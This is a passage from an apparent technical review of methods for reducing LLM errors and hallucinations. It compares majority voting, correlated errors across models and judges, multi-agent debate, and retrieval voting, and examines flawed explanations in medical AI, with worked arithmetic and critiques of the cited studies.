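Self-consistency applies this idea to repeated answers from one model. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues sampled 40 worked solutions to each problem, ignored the working and kept the most common final answer. With Google's PaLM 540B, this raised accuracy on school math from 56.5% to 74.4%, but on a test of common sense only from 79.0% to 80.7%. They argued that voting helps because different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different answers.

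A vote picks the answer the model gives most often, so it removes occasional errors but keeps an error that is more common than the right answer. If the wrong answers are scattered, a vote can succeed even when the model is usually wrong. For example, a model that gives the right dose 40% of the time and six wrong doses 10% of the time each will usually elect the right one, given enough samples. But if it gives the right dose 40% of the time and one particular wrong dose 45% of the time, more samples make that wrong dose more likely to win.

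Average accuracy doesn't show whether a vote will help. Suppose a model is always right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and right a quarter of the time on the other 40%. Its average accuracy is 70%, like that of the voters above, but a majority vote of five answers lowers it to 64%, because voting can't raise accuracy on the easy questions and reduces it on the hard ones.

Hard benchmarks contain many questions of this second kind. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports wrong-consensus shares of 42% to 60% in four sets of runs on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. A calculation that treated every question as equally hard predicted at most 0.6% for three of those sets and 8.8% for the fourth.

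Cleverer ways of counting votes improve little on a simple majority. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) drew 128 answers to each of 12,032 questions from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and divided them into 16 groups with one vote each. A simple majority was right on 40.7% of questions. Letting groups with divided answers pass part of their vote to groups with similar reasoning raised this to 42.2%. Even a rule that chose the right answer whenever any group had voted for it would have reached only 44.7%.

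### Different models, same mistakes

Different models often make the same mistakes, so a vote among them can still pick a wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

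Some wrong options are tempting to anyone who half knows the subject, so models can be expected to share more errors than they would if they chose at random. Shared errors harm a vote whatever their cause. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues found no public sign of a connection between them. A pipeline that polled both would gain little from the second vote.

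Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared error because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Error consistency corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong. "Expected" is the share for two independent models with the same accuracies, a₁ and a₂:

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

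If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, the expected share of questions that both get right or both get wrong is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If the observed share is 0.91, error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A score of 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they miss exactly the same questions.

The measure gives two models a score of 1 if they miss the same questions, even when their wrong answers differ and their votes would therefore be split. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) addressed this drawback in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* with a version called CAPA, which counts agreement only when models favor the same option and uses the probability each model gives every option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from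 different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes became. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

Those models are now old, but the pattern seems to persist. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate frontier judges tested, including judges from different providers.

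A standard formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation, r, into the number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

With ten judges and r = 0.21, the panel is equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above 2.6.

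Kohli's judges had to decide how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The panel was right on 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% of items in three datasets, while the best single judge scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. This comparison favors the single judge a little, because Kohli picked the best one after seeing the scores. The labels treated as correct were the majority opinions of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may reflect a different idea of what counts as a contradiction.

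A benchmark with answers fixed by law shows the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

A vote can still be more accurate than its average member even when it is less accurate than its best one, and in fact-checking the vote of five did improve on one reading by the same model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that consensus across models can outperform a trained scorer of reasoning steps, though by its own analysis the result depends on how much the models' errors differ. A clinic that has test questions with known answers should first check whether one model beats the panel.

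A unanimous vote can also be wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers to each medical exam question. In three datasets, all eight agreed on more than half of the questions, and 13% to 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous answers tested. Giving it retrieved evidence against the answer overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and 3% to 6% of the right ones.

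That is a useful signal, but it leaves most of the errors in place. It also produces many false alarms because right answers outnumber wrong ones. Suppose 134 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and the evidence overturns 20% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones. It would then overturn 27 wrong answers and 35 right ones. A person should check each overturned answer, since the new answer may be worse.

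### Voting when no two drafts match

Code can count votes only if it can identify matching answers. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) recommends voting to remedy hallucination, based on arithmetic and clinical questions, but a leaflet has no final answer to extract. "Take with food" and "take during a meal" give the same advice, but their wording doesn't match.

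*Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) describes several substitutes for exact matching. In one, a model reads all the drafts and picks the most consistent. Another represents each draft's meaning as a list of numbers and compares the lists. AgentCTG also chooses among whole drafts, by adding up reviewer scores. But every draft may contain an error. If one leaflet has the wrong dose, another the wrong meal advice and a third an invented side effect, choosing any of them releases a mistake. A vote on each claim would reject all three mistakes by two to one.

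*Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on biographies of 183 people. The model wrote ten drafts about each person and split them into facts. It then scored each fact by the share of the other nine drafts that supported it. The final text was either the draft with the highest average score or a new draft written from the best-supported facts. An automatic judge compared the results with Wikipedia.

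| Method | Accurate facts, Llama 2 7B | Facts per text, 7B | Accurate facts, Llama 2 70B | Facts per text, 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One draft | 53.2% | 16.8 | 63.1% | 20.0 |
| Model picks the most consistent draft | 53.5% | 15.9 | 61.6% | 20.4 |
| Draft with the best-supported facts | 58.2% | 15.9 | 66.5% | 19.4 |
| New draft from well-supported facts | 67.7% | 14.9 | 73.1% | 18.3 |

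Asking the model to pick a whole draft barely helped. Scoring the facts led to a better choice from the same kind of drafts, and rewriting helped more. The rewritten drafts were slightly shorter, but leaving facts out doesn't explain the gain. With the 7B model, the averages imply that accurate facts rose from about 8.9 to 10.1 per biography, while inaccurate ones fell from 7.9 to 4.8.

The method needs roughly 1,500 short model calls for one biography, because it checks about 17 facts in each of ten drafts against the nine other drafts. Wang, Song and colleagues didn't give the simpler methods a similar amount of compute. However, the 70B model got most of the improvement with only two drafts, reaching 70.4% with about 40 checks. Both models date from 2023, and the stronger one gained less, so a current model might gain less still. The method also can't remove a false claim that appears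 in most drafts, and the 7B model gave high scores to some incorrect facts.

Versions that need less computation compare larger pieces of text. *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (2024) treats each sentence as a fact, groups similar sentences from different drafts and merges the consistent ones. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues, 2025) lines up five drafts word by word, using a technique from DNA and protein analysis, and has a second model compare only the passages that differ. The system keeps text that appears in a chosen share of the drafts and smooths the grammar.

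The size of the improvement is unclear because Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues report a gain in factual precision of up to 31% in their abstract but 56% in their introduction. They also count an abstention as perfect precision, but they report the number of supported facts too, so readers can see whether a gain comes from abstaining.

### Voting on retrieved evidence

Voting can also follow a search for evidence. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, finds passages related to a question and gives them to the model before it answers. If the passages are misleading, the model may base a false answer on them, a problem known as "hallucination on hallucination." *Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting* (Xie and Sun, 2026) proposes VOTE-RAG to reduce this problem. Three agents each write a search query, and code pools all the passages they find. This stage is called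 retrieval voting, although it keeps every passage. Three more agents then answer from the full pool, and the most common answer wins.

The test used Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Dataset | Type of question | Ordinary RAG | VOTE-RAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | General facts | 38.2% | 37.2% |
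| TriviaQA | General facts | 60.8% | 61.1% |
| PopQA | General facts | 37.6% | 38.9% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Facts from several documents | 14.8% | 28.6% |
| HotpotQA | Facts from several documents | 25.8% | 29.8% |
| StrategyQA | Yes or no, common sense | 62.6% | 61.6% |

VOTE-RAG nearly doubled accuracy on one dataset, gained four points on another, and gained 1.3 points on PopQA. The other three differences are about one point or less, and two of them are losses. Two of the VOTE-RAG scores, 61.1% and 38.9%, are impossible for a single run on 500 questions, because each answer is worth 0.2 points. They may be averages of several runs, but Xie and Sun don't say so.

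The large gains came on questions that need several documents, where three queries have a better chance of finding them all. Wider retrieval may therefore explain most of the improvement. The paper doesn't test a single agent answering from the pooled passages, which would have shown what the vote added. It concludes that the system substantially reduces hallucinations but reports no hallucination rate, and an answer that doesn't match the reference isn't necessarily a hallucination.

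### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive result for voting. GPT-4.1 mini solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, a puzzle in which the player moves the disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the test allowed no mistakes.

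Each model call made a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new positions. The system kept sampling until one answer led every other by k votes. In the worst case, where all the wrong votes go to the same answer, the chance of getting a step right is

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

where p is the accuracy of one sample. This is the margin formula again, with the lead fixed in advance. Raising the result to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run. If one sample in 1,000 is wrong, a run without voting has practically no chance. A required lead of two votes gives a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives 99.9%.

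Meyerson and colleagues required the winning answer to lead by three votes, and the system made every move correctly. Shared errors still occurred, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. To limit shared errors, the system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these often came from confused reasoning. When a more forgiving program repaired the formatting instead, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent.

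An ordinary computer program can solve this puzzle, as the paper acknowledges. The experiment shows that voting can make an unreliable model follow known instructions almost perfectly, under conditions that ordinary prose rarely meets:

- **One right answer.** Each position has one correct next move under the given strategy, so correct votes match exactly. A leaflet can continue with many good sentences.
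- **Small, separate steps.** The disk positions tell the next call everything it needs. A sentence in a leaflet depends on what the earlier sentences said and how they said it.
- **A known strategy.** The prompt explained how to solve the puzzle. No comparable recipe turns the writing of a leaflet into steps with one right answer each.
- **No wrong answer more likely than the right one.** A common misconception breaks this condition. If p is 0.4 and one wrong answer takes the other 0.6, requiring a lead of three votes lowers accuracy from 40% to 23%.

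Some decisions within a writing pipeline come closer to meeting these conditions, such as whether to block a harmful draft or which starting dose to state. The agents could vote on the dose, and code could insert the winner into a fixed sentence. But when the clinic's fact sheet already gives the dose, copying it takes less compute and doesn't depend on which dose most agents choose.

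## Does discussion among agents beat the same budget spent on independent answers?

Agents in a discussion, also called a debate, see one another's answers, unlike agents that only vote. An agent that tells patients to take metformin on an empty stomach might correct itself after reading another agent's reasoning, or it might persuade the others to drop the right advice. Each extra round uses as many calls as a new set of independent answers, so a fair comparison is with a larger vote that uses the same total number of calls.

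Designs differ in which agents read which answers and in how the discussion ends. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that most systems finish with a majority vote, a judge's decision or a consensus, and that almost all stop after a fixed number of rounds.

### From 225 gems to 595

The standard procedure comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Each agent first answers alone. Code then sends each agent the others' answers with a prompt to update its own, and repeats this step for as many rounds as the designer chooses.

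In one of their examples, two agents count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. In the first round, one agent answers 225 and the other gives the correct total, 595, which it keeps throughout. In the second round, the mistaken agent accepts that there are 140 rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. In the third, it switches to 595.

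Discussion can also produce an answer that no agent gave at first, which a vote can't do. Du and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard how long it takes to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute if a 20-minute computer restart interrupts the download at 40% and it has to begin again. ChatGPT said 120 minutes and Bard said 100. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT added up the 40 wasted minutes, the 20-minute restart and a full 100-minute download to get 160, the correct answer.

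Discussion got its reputation for reducing hallucination from the results of Du and colleagues, whose main tests used GPT-3.5 with three agents and two rounds. They reported that accuracy on biographies of computer scientists rose from 66.0% with one agent to 73.8% with discussion. On 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it rose from 63.9% to 71.1%.

Du and colleagues did not include a vote in the biography or multiple-choice tests because they considered the answers hard to compare. Biographies are hard to compare, but code can easily count multiple-choice answers. On school math, one agent solved 77 of 100 problems, a vote solved 81 and discussion solved 85. Discussion had a much clearer lead over the vote on arithmetic, at 81.8% to 69.0%.

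The biography score also misses many hallucinations. Du and colleagues took a list of facts about each person from Wikipedia and asked ChatGPT whether the biography agreed with them. An invented prize would not lower the score unless it conflicted with a fact on the list, a weakness they acknowledge.

### Why the average can stay level

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little from discussion. It models an agent's belief as a count for each possible answer. The agent gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. After each round, the agent adds one to the matching count for every answer it has just seen, including its own.

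Suppose five identical agents must decide whether patients should take metformin with food. Each starts with 6 counts for "with food," the right answer, and 4 for "without food," so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five first answers will be right. Once an agent has added all five to its ten original counts, its expected chance of being right is

(6 + 5 × 0.6) ÷ (10 + 5) = 9 ÷ 15 = 0.6

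If all five first answers happen to be right, the chance rises to 11/15, or 73%. If all five are wrong, it falls to 6/15, or 40%. These ups and downs cancel out on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, meaning that the expected next value always equals the present one:

E[pₜ | beliefs in round t − 1] = pₜ₋₁

Here pₜ is the agent's belief in the right answer after round t. The theorem holds if the agent reads answers from agents whose average belief in the right answer equals its own.

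This result concerns the accuracy of individual agents, not of their majority vote. In the metformin example, a majority vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of discussion, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but a majority vote is right only 67.5% of the time, because all five agents have updated on the same answers and are more likely to be wrong together. Under these assumptions, the agents should vote before they discuss.

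Choi and colleagues compared the two methods on seven sets of questions, using five agents. The table shows average accuracy when every agent could read all the others' answers.

| Model | One agent | Vote on first answers | After two rounds of debate | After five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

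The vote did better with both models, even though it needed only the five first answers. But with Qwen, the whole difference comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With Llama, the vote still led by 2.5 points without arithmetic.

The only test on longer text used news summaries, and the summaries' scores changed little from round to round. But the scores measured how many words a summary shared with a reference summary, which is a poor measure of hallucination.

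### When the assumptions fail

In the theorem, agents count answers without weighing the reasoning. Real agents also read arguments, and a correct calculation can be more persuasive than a faulty one. In the download example, ChatGPT combined parts of two wrong answers rather than counting answers.

Choi and colleagues tested how well discussion could work if it favored correct answers. In one version, an agent that had given the right answer could no longer change it. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for voting. No working pipeline can do this, because it would need the right answer in advance. In a practical substitute, agents kept an answer if it matched the majority. This version reached 76.3% after two rounds, which is better than ordinary debate but no better than voting.

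When agents differ in ability, weak agents improve on average by reading stronger ones' answers, while strong agents get worse. Choi and colleagues prove that a measure of the team's combined belief stays level in such teams. In one test, they gave Qwen agents different roles, including a doctor and a psychologist, and asked them medical exam questions. Two rounds of debate scored 84.2%, and the vote scored 82.4%. The percentages fit a test of 272 questions, which would make the difference five questions.

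Discussion is easier to justify when agents have different information. If only one agent has the clinic's fact sheet, its answer can give the others information they lacked. Five copies of a model with the same sheet have much less to share. Most tests of discussion use agents with identical information, so they may underestimate its value in pipelines where each agent searches a different set of documents, though those pipelines could instead give every agent all the documents.

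### Nine answers, with and without discussion

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran the broadest comparison of discussion and independent answers in which both methods produced the same number of answers. They tested 23 open models, most of them small, because strong models already answer nearly all the questions in common benchmarks correctly. In the discussion method, three agents discussed each question over three rounds, producing nine answers. In the independent method, the same model answered each question nine times, and a majority vote decided the final answer.

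| Test | One answer | Discussion | Vote of nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School math | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Discussion clearly beat a single answer on three of the four tests, but it never clearly beat the vote. The only statistically significant difference between the two methods was the vote's lead on common sense.

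The agents wrote about as many tokens in the discussion as in the vote, but in the discussion they also read each other's answers, so the total number of tokens was 3.4 times as high and the runs took 1.6 times as long. If the budget covers tokens read as well as written, the vote could have used roughly 30 answers instead of nine.

Ferreira and colleagues also had the models write biographies of 40 computer scientists, and language models judged the claims against reference articles. Among the claims the judges could verify, 54.6% were accurate with one agent, 55.6% after discussion and 64.6% in nine independent biographies. The nine biographies are a poor basis for concluding that discussion causes hallucination, because nobody voted on them or chose the best one. The judges scored all their claims together, and pooling drafts doesn't make them more accurate. Some of the gain came from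 eight models whose single biography was unusually bad. The comparison with one agent is more useful, and there discussion raised accuracy by only one point.

Technical limits can distort these comparisons in either direction. Discussions get longer every round, and in tests by Ferreira and colleagues, discussions with five of the models sometimes exceeded the software's text limit. Agents then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. Before the researchers fixed this, discussion trailed a vote with the same budget by 1.84 points. Afterward, the gap was 0.06. On a set of hard science questions, a different limit cut off some models' reasoning and hurt the vote more than the discussion. Discussion appeared to lead by 3.2 points, but with the limit corrected it trailed by 0.6, well within the range of chance.

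### Teams of different models

Teams that mix different models offer better evidence that discussion can repair errors. When the majority was wrong after the first round, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for single-model teams. Across the experiments, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%, so the theorem's assumption that discussion is neutral on average doesn't hold here.

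Even so, mixed teams did slightly worse than a vote. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three models and compared each team's discussion with a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models. Discussion scored 1.04 points lower on average (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61), and the result was almost the same on a second set of questions. A larger vote can also overturn a wrong majority among the first three answers, because it adds six new ones.

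Rounds after the first exchange seem to make little difference. In ten mixed teams, average accuracy rose from 84.6% on the first answers to 87.2% once the agents had read each other's work, then stayed within half a point of that through the fifth round. One exchange is probably enough for a designer who wants discussion anyway.

Discussion did beat voting in a few cases. Teams made up entirely of strong models scored 0.44 points higher when they discussed than when they voted. Some five-agent teams drawn from four models gained 2.8 points on MMLU, although similar teams lost 1.25 points on school math. With so many comparisons, a few such wins could be due to chance.

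Average accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.9% when Ferreira and colleagues gave the agents unusual personalities, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans. Three nearly identical personalities lowered accuracy more than three very different ones, so the loss doesn't seem to come from variety. The result doesn't show that a relevant role, such as a pharmacist in the leaflet pipeline, would lower accuracy.

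### Agreement without better answers

A discussion can look convincing because the agents end up agreeing. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared ten agents that read each other's answers over three rounds with ten agents that reviewed only their own. Both groups ended with a vote. The tests were difficult MMLU questions and school math problems with unusually large numbers.

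| Test | Model | One answer | Discussion | Separate self-correction | Tokens used by discussion, relative to self-correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math | Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 3.4 times |
| Math | Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 2.2 times |
| Math | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 3.3 times |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 2.8 times |
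| MMLU | Ministral 3 8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 2.2 times |
| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 2.7 times |

Separate self-correction scored higher in every row and used less than half the tokens, though the two Llama differences could be due to chance. Its large gains over a single answer don't contradict the poor record of self-correction elsewhere, because this version also used ten agents and a vote.

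A further control gave agents reasoning about unrelated problems. On math, Qwen scored 63.2% with this irrelevant reasoning and 58.8% with reasoning about the problem it was solving. Seeing the other agents' actual answers was apparently worse than seeing irrelevant text, perhaps partly because each agent saw at most 140 tokens of another's reasoning, which is often too little to check a calculation.

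Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the failure to conformity. Qwen agents on MMLU gave the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time, and this tendency was already strong when each agent saw only two others. But agents can also agree because they reached the same answer independently. Qwen agents that never saw each other's work agreed 81.7% of the time, compared with 90.1% after discussion. Conformity probably explains this 8.4-point increase better than it explains the full 85.5%.

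They also found that teams often discarded right answers. With Ministral on MMLU, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer on 81% of questions, but the team chose it on only 62%. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because ten agents guessing at random among four options would include the right answer 94% of the time. Ministral's math result is more worrying because those problems have no list of options. At least one agent was right on 53% of them, but the team was right on only 20.7%.

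The balance between repairs and damage helps explain why discussion adds so little. On MMLU, Qwen agents corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers after discussion and abandoned 12.9% of their right ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna consider this a constructive exchange and blame the vote for the team's disappointing score. But at those rates, discussion stops helping once about 59% of the answers are right:

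18.9 ÷ (18.9 + 12.9) = 0.594

Qwen started at 57.3%, so it had almost nothing to gain. The collapse in the table is unsurprising for Ministral on math, where agents abandoned 70% of their right answers and corrected only 10.7% of their wrong ones.

### Equal budgets for thinking

Another way to use the same budget is to let one agent think for longer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared this with five multi-agent designs. Every system had the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working out its answer. The questions required combining several facts, and the models ranged from a small Qwen model to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

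In theory, a message from one agent to another can't contain more information about the right answer than the material the agent wrote it from. An ideal reader with all the material should therefore do at least as well as one who sees only the messages. This may not hold in practice, because real models can overlook or misread parts of the material.

The table shows average accuracy for one agent, for two agents that answer and criticize each other, and for several agents that answer independently before a judge picks the best answer.

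| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Debate | Independent answers and a judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

A single agent did best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. Debate was the most consistently strong multi-agent design, and it beat independent answers at all but the largest budget shown. This is the best evidence here that discussion can be a good use of tokens. However, the independent answers went to a judge, so the experiment doesn't show that debate would beat a majority vote.

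Debate did particularly well with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions. With a budget of 5,000 thinking tokens, it scored 47.0%, compared with 41.9% for one agent and 45.5% for one agent told to analyze the question more carefully. Together with the small gain for teams of strong models, this could mean that better models make better use of discussion. But the debaters may simply have used more thinking tokens, because the budget was only an upper limit and Gemini tended to stop well before reaching it when it worked alone.

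Multi-agent designs also became competitive when the input was badly damaged. Tran and Kiela hid or replaced part of the text given to a Qwen model. A single agent was more accurate when 30% of the tokens were affected, but a team that worked through the question in steps did better at 70%. Neither deleting text nor adding irrelevant sentences put the team ahead. The team passed its work along a chain and didn't debate, so the result is weak evidence about discussion.

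### The hallucination figures credited to Grok 4.20

A popular claim about a commercial product, the multi-agent version of xAI's Grok 4.20, seems to contradict these modest results. According to a post by the software vendor Verdent, xAI said that the system's four agents cut hallucinations by 65% compared with a single model, from about 12% to 4.2%.

The same numbers appeared in coverage of an earlier product. xAI's November 2025 announcement, *Grok 4.1*, compares the model's hallucination rate with that of Grok 4 Fast on real user questions. VentureBeat reported rates of 12.09% for Grok 4 Fast and 4.22% for Grok 4.1, a 65% reduction. TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users* gives the same figures.

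Both systems in that test were single models with web search, answering without extended reasoning. xAI attributes the improvement to changes in training. People repeating the figures therefore seem to have applied them to a different product. No known xAI statement applies them to Grok 4.20's four agents.

Verdent also cites an independent test in which Grok 4.20 avoided hallucination 78% of the time as support for the multi-agent design, but that result is for the reasoning model, which is a separate product from the multi-agent system. The test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, lists a 22% hallucination rate for "Grok 4.20 0309 (Reasoning)" and 17% for a later version also labeled "Reasoning." The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* describes three variants (with reasoning, without it, and multi-agent), and Cloudflare's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent* lists the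 multi-agent variant under its own name.

The two sets of percentages also measure different things. xAI counted the share of claims in an answer that contained errors. Artificial Analysis takes only the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates how often it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines 32, its hallucination rate on this test is 8 ÷ 40, or 20%. The same model could score 22% on one measure and 4.2% on the other.

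## Do better answers come with fewer invented statements?

Most tests of voting and discussion score only the final answer, so they can't show whether the reasons given for it are true. Suppose a doctor asks a pipeline whether a patient should stay on metformin. The right answer is to stop, because the patient's kidneys are failing. If the pipeline recommends stopping because of a history of heart failure that isn't in the patient's notes, it still gets full marks on a multiple-choice test. The doctor will stop the metformin, but may then choose a replacement to suit a heart condition the patient doesn't have.

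### Right answers with wrong reasons

A language model generates its reasons token by token, like the rest of its text, so they may be false or may not have influenced the answer. An explanation also makes many claims, any of which can be false, while the answer to a multiple-choice exam question is a single letter.

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), physicians checked GPT-4V's explanations for 207 image quizzes from a medical journal. The model chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, but 35.5% of those answers came with a flawed explanation. Most of the flaws were in its descriptions of the images. In one case it correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't recognize that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same cause. The physicians also counted minor omissions as flaws, so the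 share of explanations with invented findings was probably lower.

Readers don't reliably notice errors in an explanation when its conclusion is right. In a randomized experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists, most of them with advice from GPT-4, each diagnosed 20 cases. When the model gave a correct diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, radiologists agreed with it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was right and 94.0% if it was wrong. With two other formats, agreement fell by 9 and 13 percentage points when the explanation was wrong, so some readers may have noticed. Overall, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were still 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without the model. The experiment scored only diagnoses, so it doesn't show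 how often a false reason would have affected treatment.

A reason can also be true but have no influence on the answer. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*. They asked six models 150 medical exam questions, then removed each concept a model cited and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the cited concepts.

That figure is hard to interpret because a case may contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing one needn't change the answer even if the model used it. An unstable answer can also change by chance. In the paper's worked example, one of the concepts counted as influencing the answer is DiGeorge syndrome, which appears nowhere in the printed case or its answer options.

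Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers, but their lists of cited concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. They conclude that models can give the same answer for different reasons. But when one model answered the same question repeatedly, its own lists overlapped by 3% to 14%. The low overlap between models may therefore reflect how freely models choose and word their lists.

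### Counting hallucinations in the explanations

In October 2026, Jang and colleagues measured correct answers and hallucinations in the same outputs. They compared a single agent with three pipelines:

- **Panel.** Three specialists answer separately, and a moderator keeps only conclusions that at least two of them support.
- **Discussion.** Three agents exchange and revise answers over two rounds, and a final agent combines their positions.
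- **Layered hierarchy.** Three agents propose answers, three more write improved versions after reading all the proposals, and a final agent combines those.

All agents in a pipeline ran on the same model, which was GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B or the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered exam questions and questions about patients' discharge notes, and flagged unsupported statements in discharge summaries, with 200 items per task. An LLM judge then split each explanation into claims. It checked the exam explanations against medical references. For the other two tasks, it checked the explanations against the patient's documents and looked for internal contradictions.

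This gave 36 comparisons between a pipeline and a single agent on the same model and task. The pipeline scored higher on the task in 23 of them. Some leads were small. DeepSeek's best pipeline raised its exam score from 87.5% to 89.5%, a difference of four questions. GPT-5.4-mini gained more at finding unsupported statements. Its F1 score, which falls when a system misses errors or flags sound text, rose from 0.415 to 0.497.

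Hallucination followed a different pattern. It changed measurably in 12 of the 36 comparisons, falling in four and rising in eight. All the decreases were for GPT-5.4-mini, and the increases were spread over the other three models. At the 95% level used here, chance alone would produce about two such changes in 36, so the models seem to respond differently.

The table gives the average share of claims in the exam explanations that were hallucinated, for the two models that Jang and colleagues also tested in larger pipelines.

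| System | GPT-5.4-mini, three agents | GPT-5.4-mini, seven agents | Llama-3.2-3B, three agents | Llama-3.2-3B, seven agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel | 13.1% | 13.6% | 32.6% | 33.6% |
| Discussion | 14.3% | 14.8% | 35.1% | 33.7% |
| Layered hierarchy | 13.6% | 15.1% | 32.5% | 33.7% |

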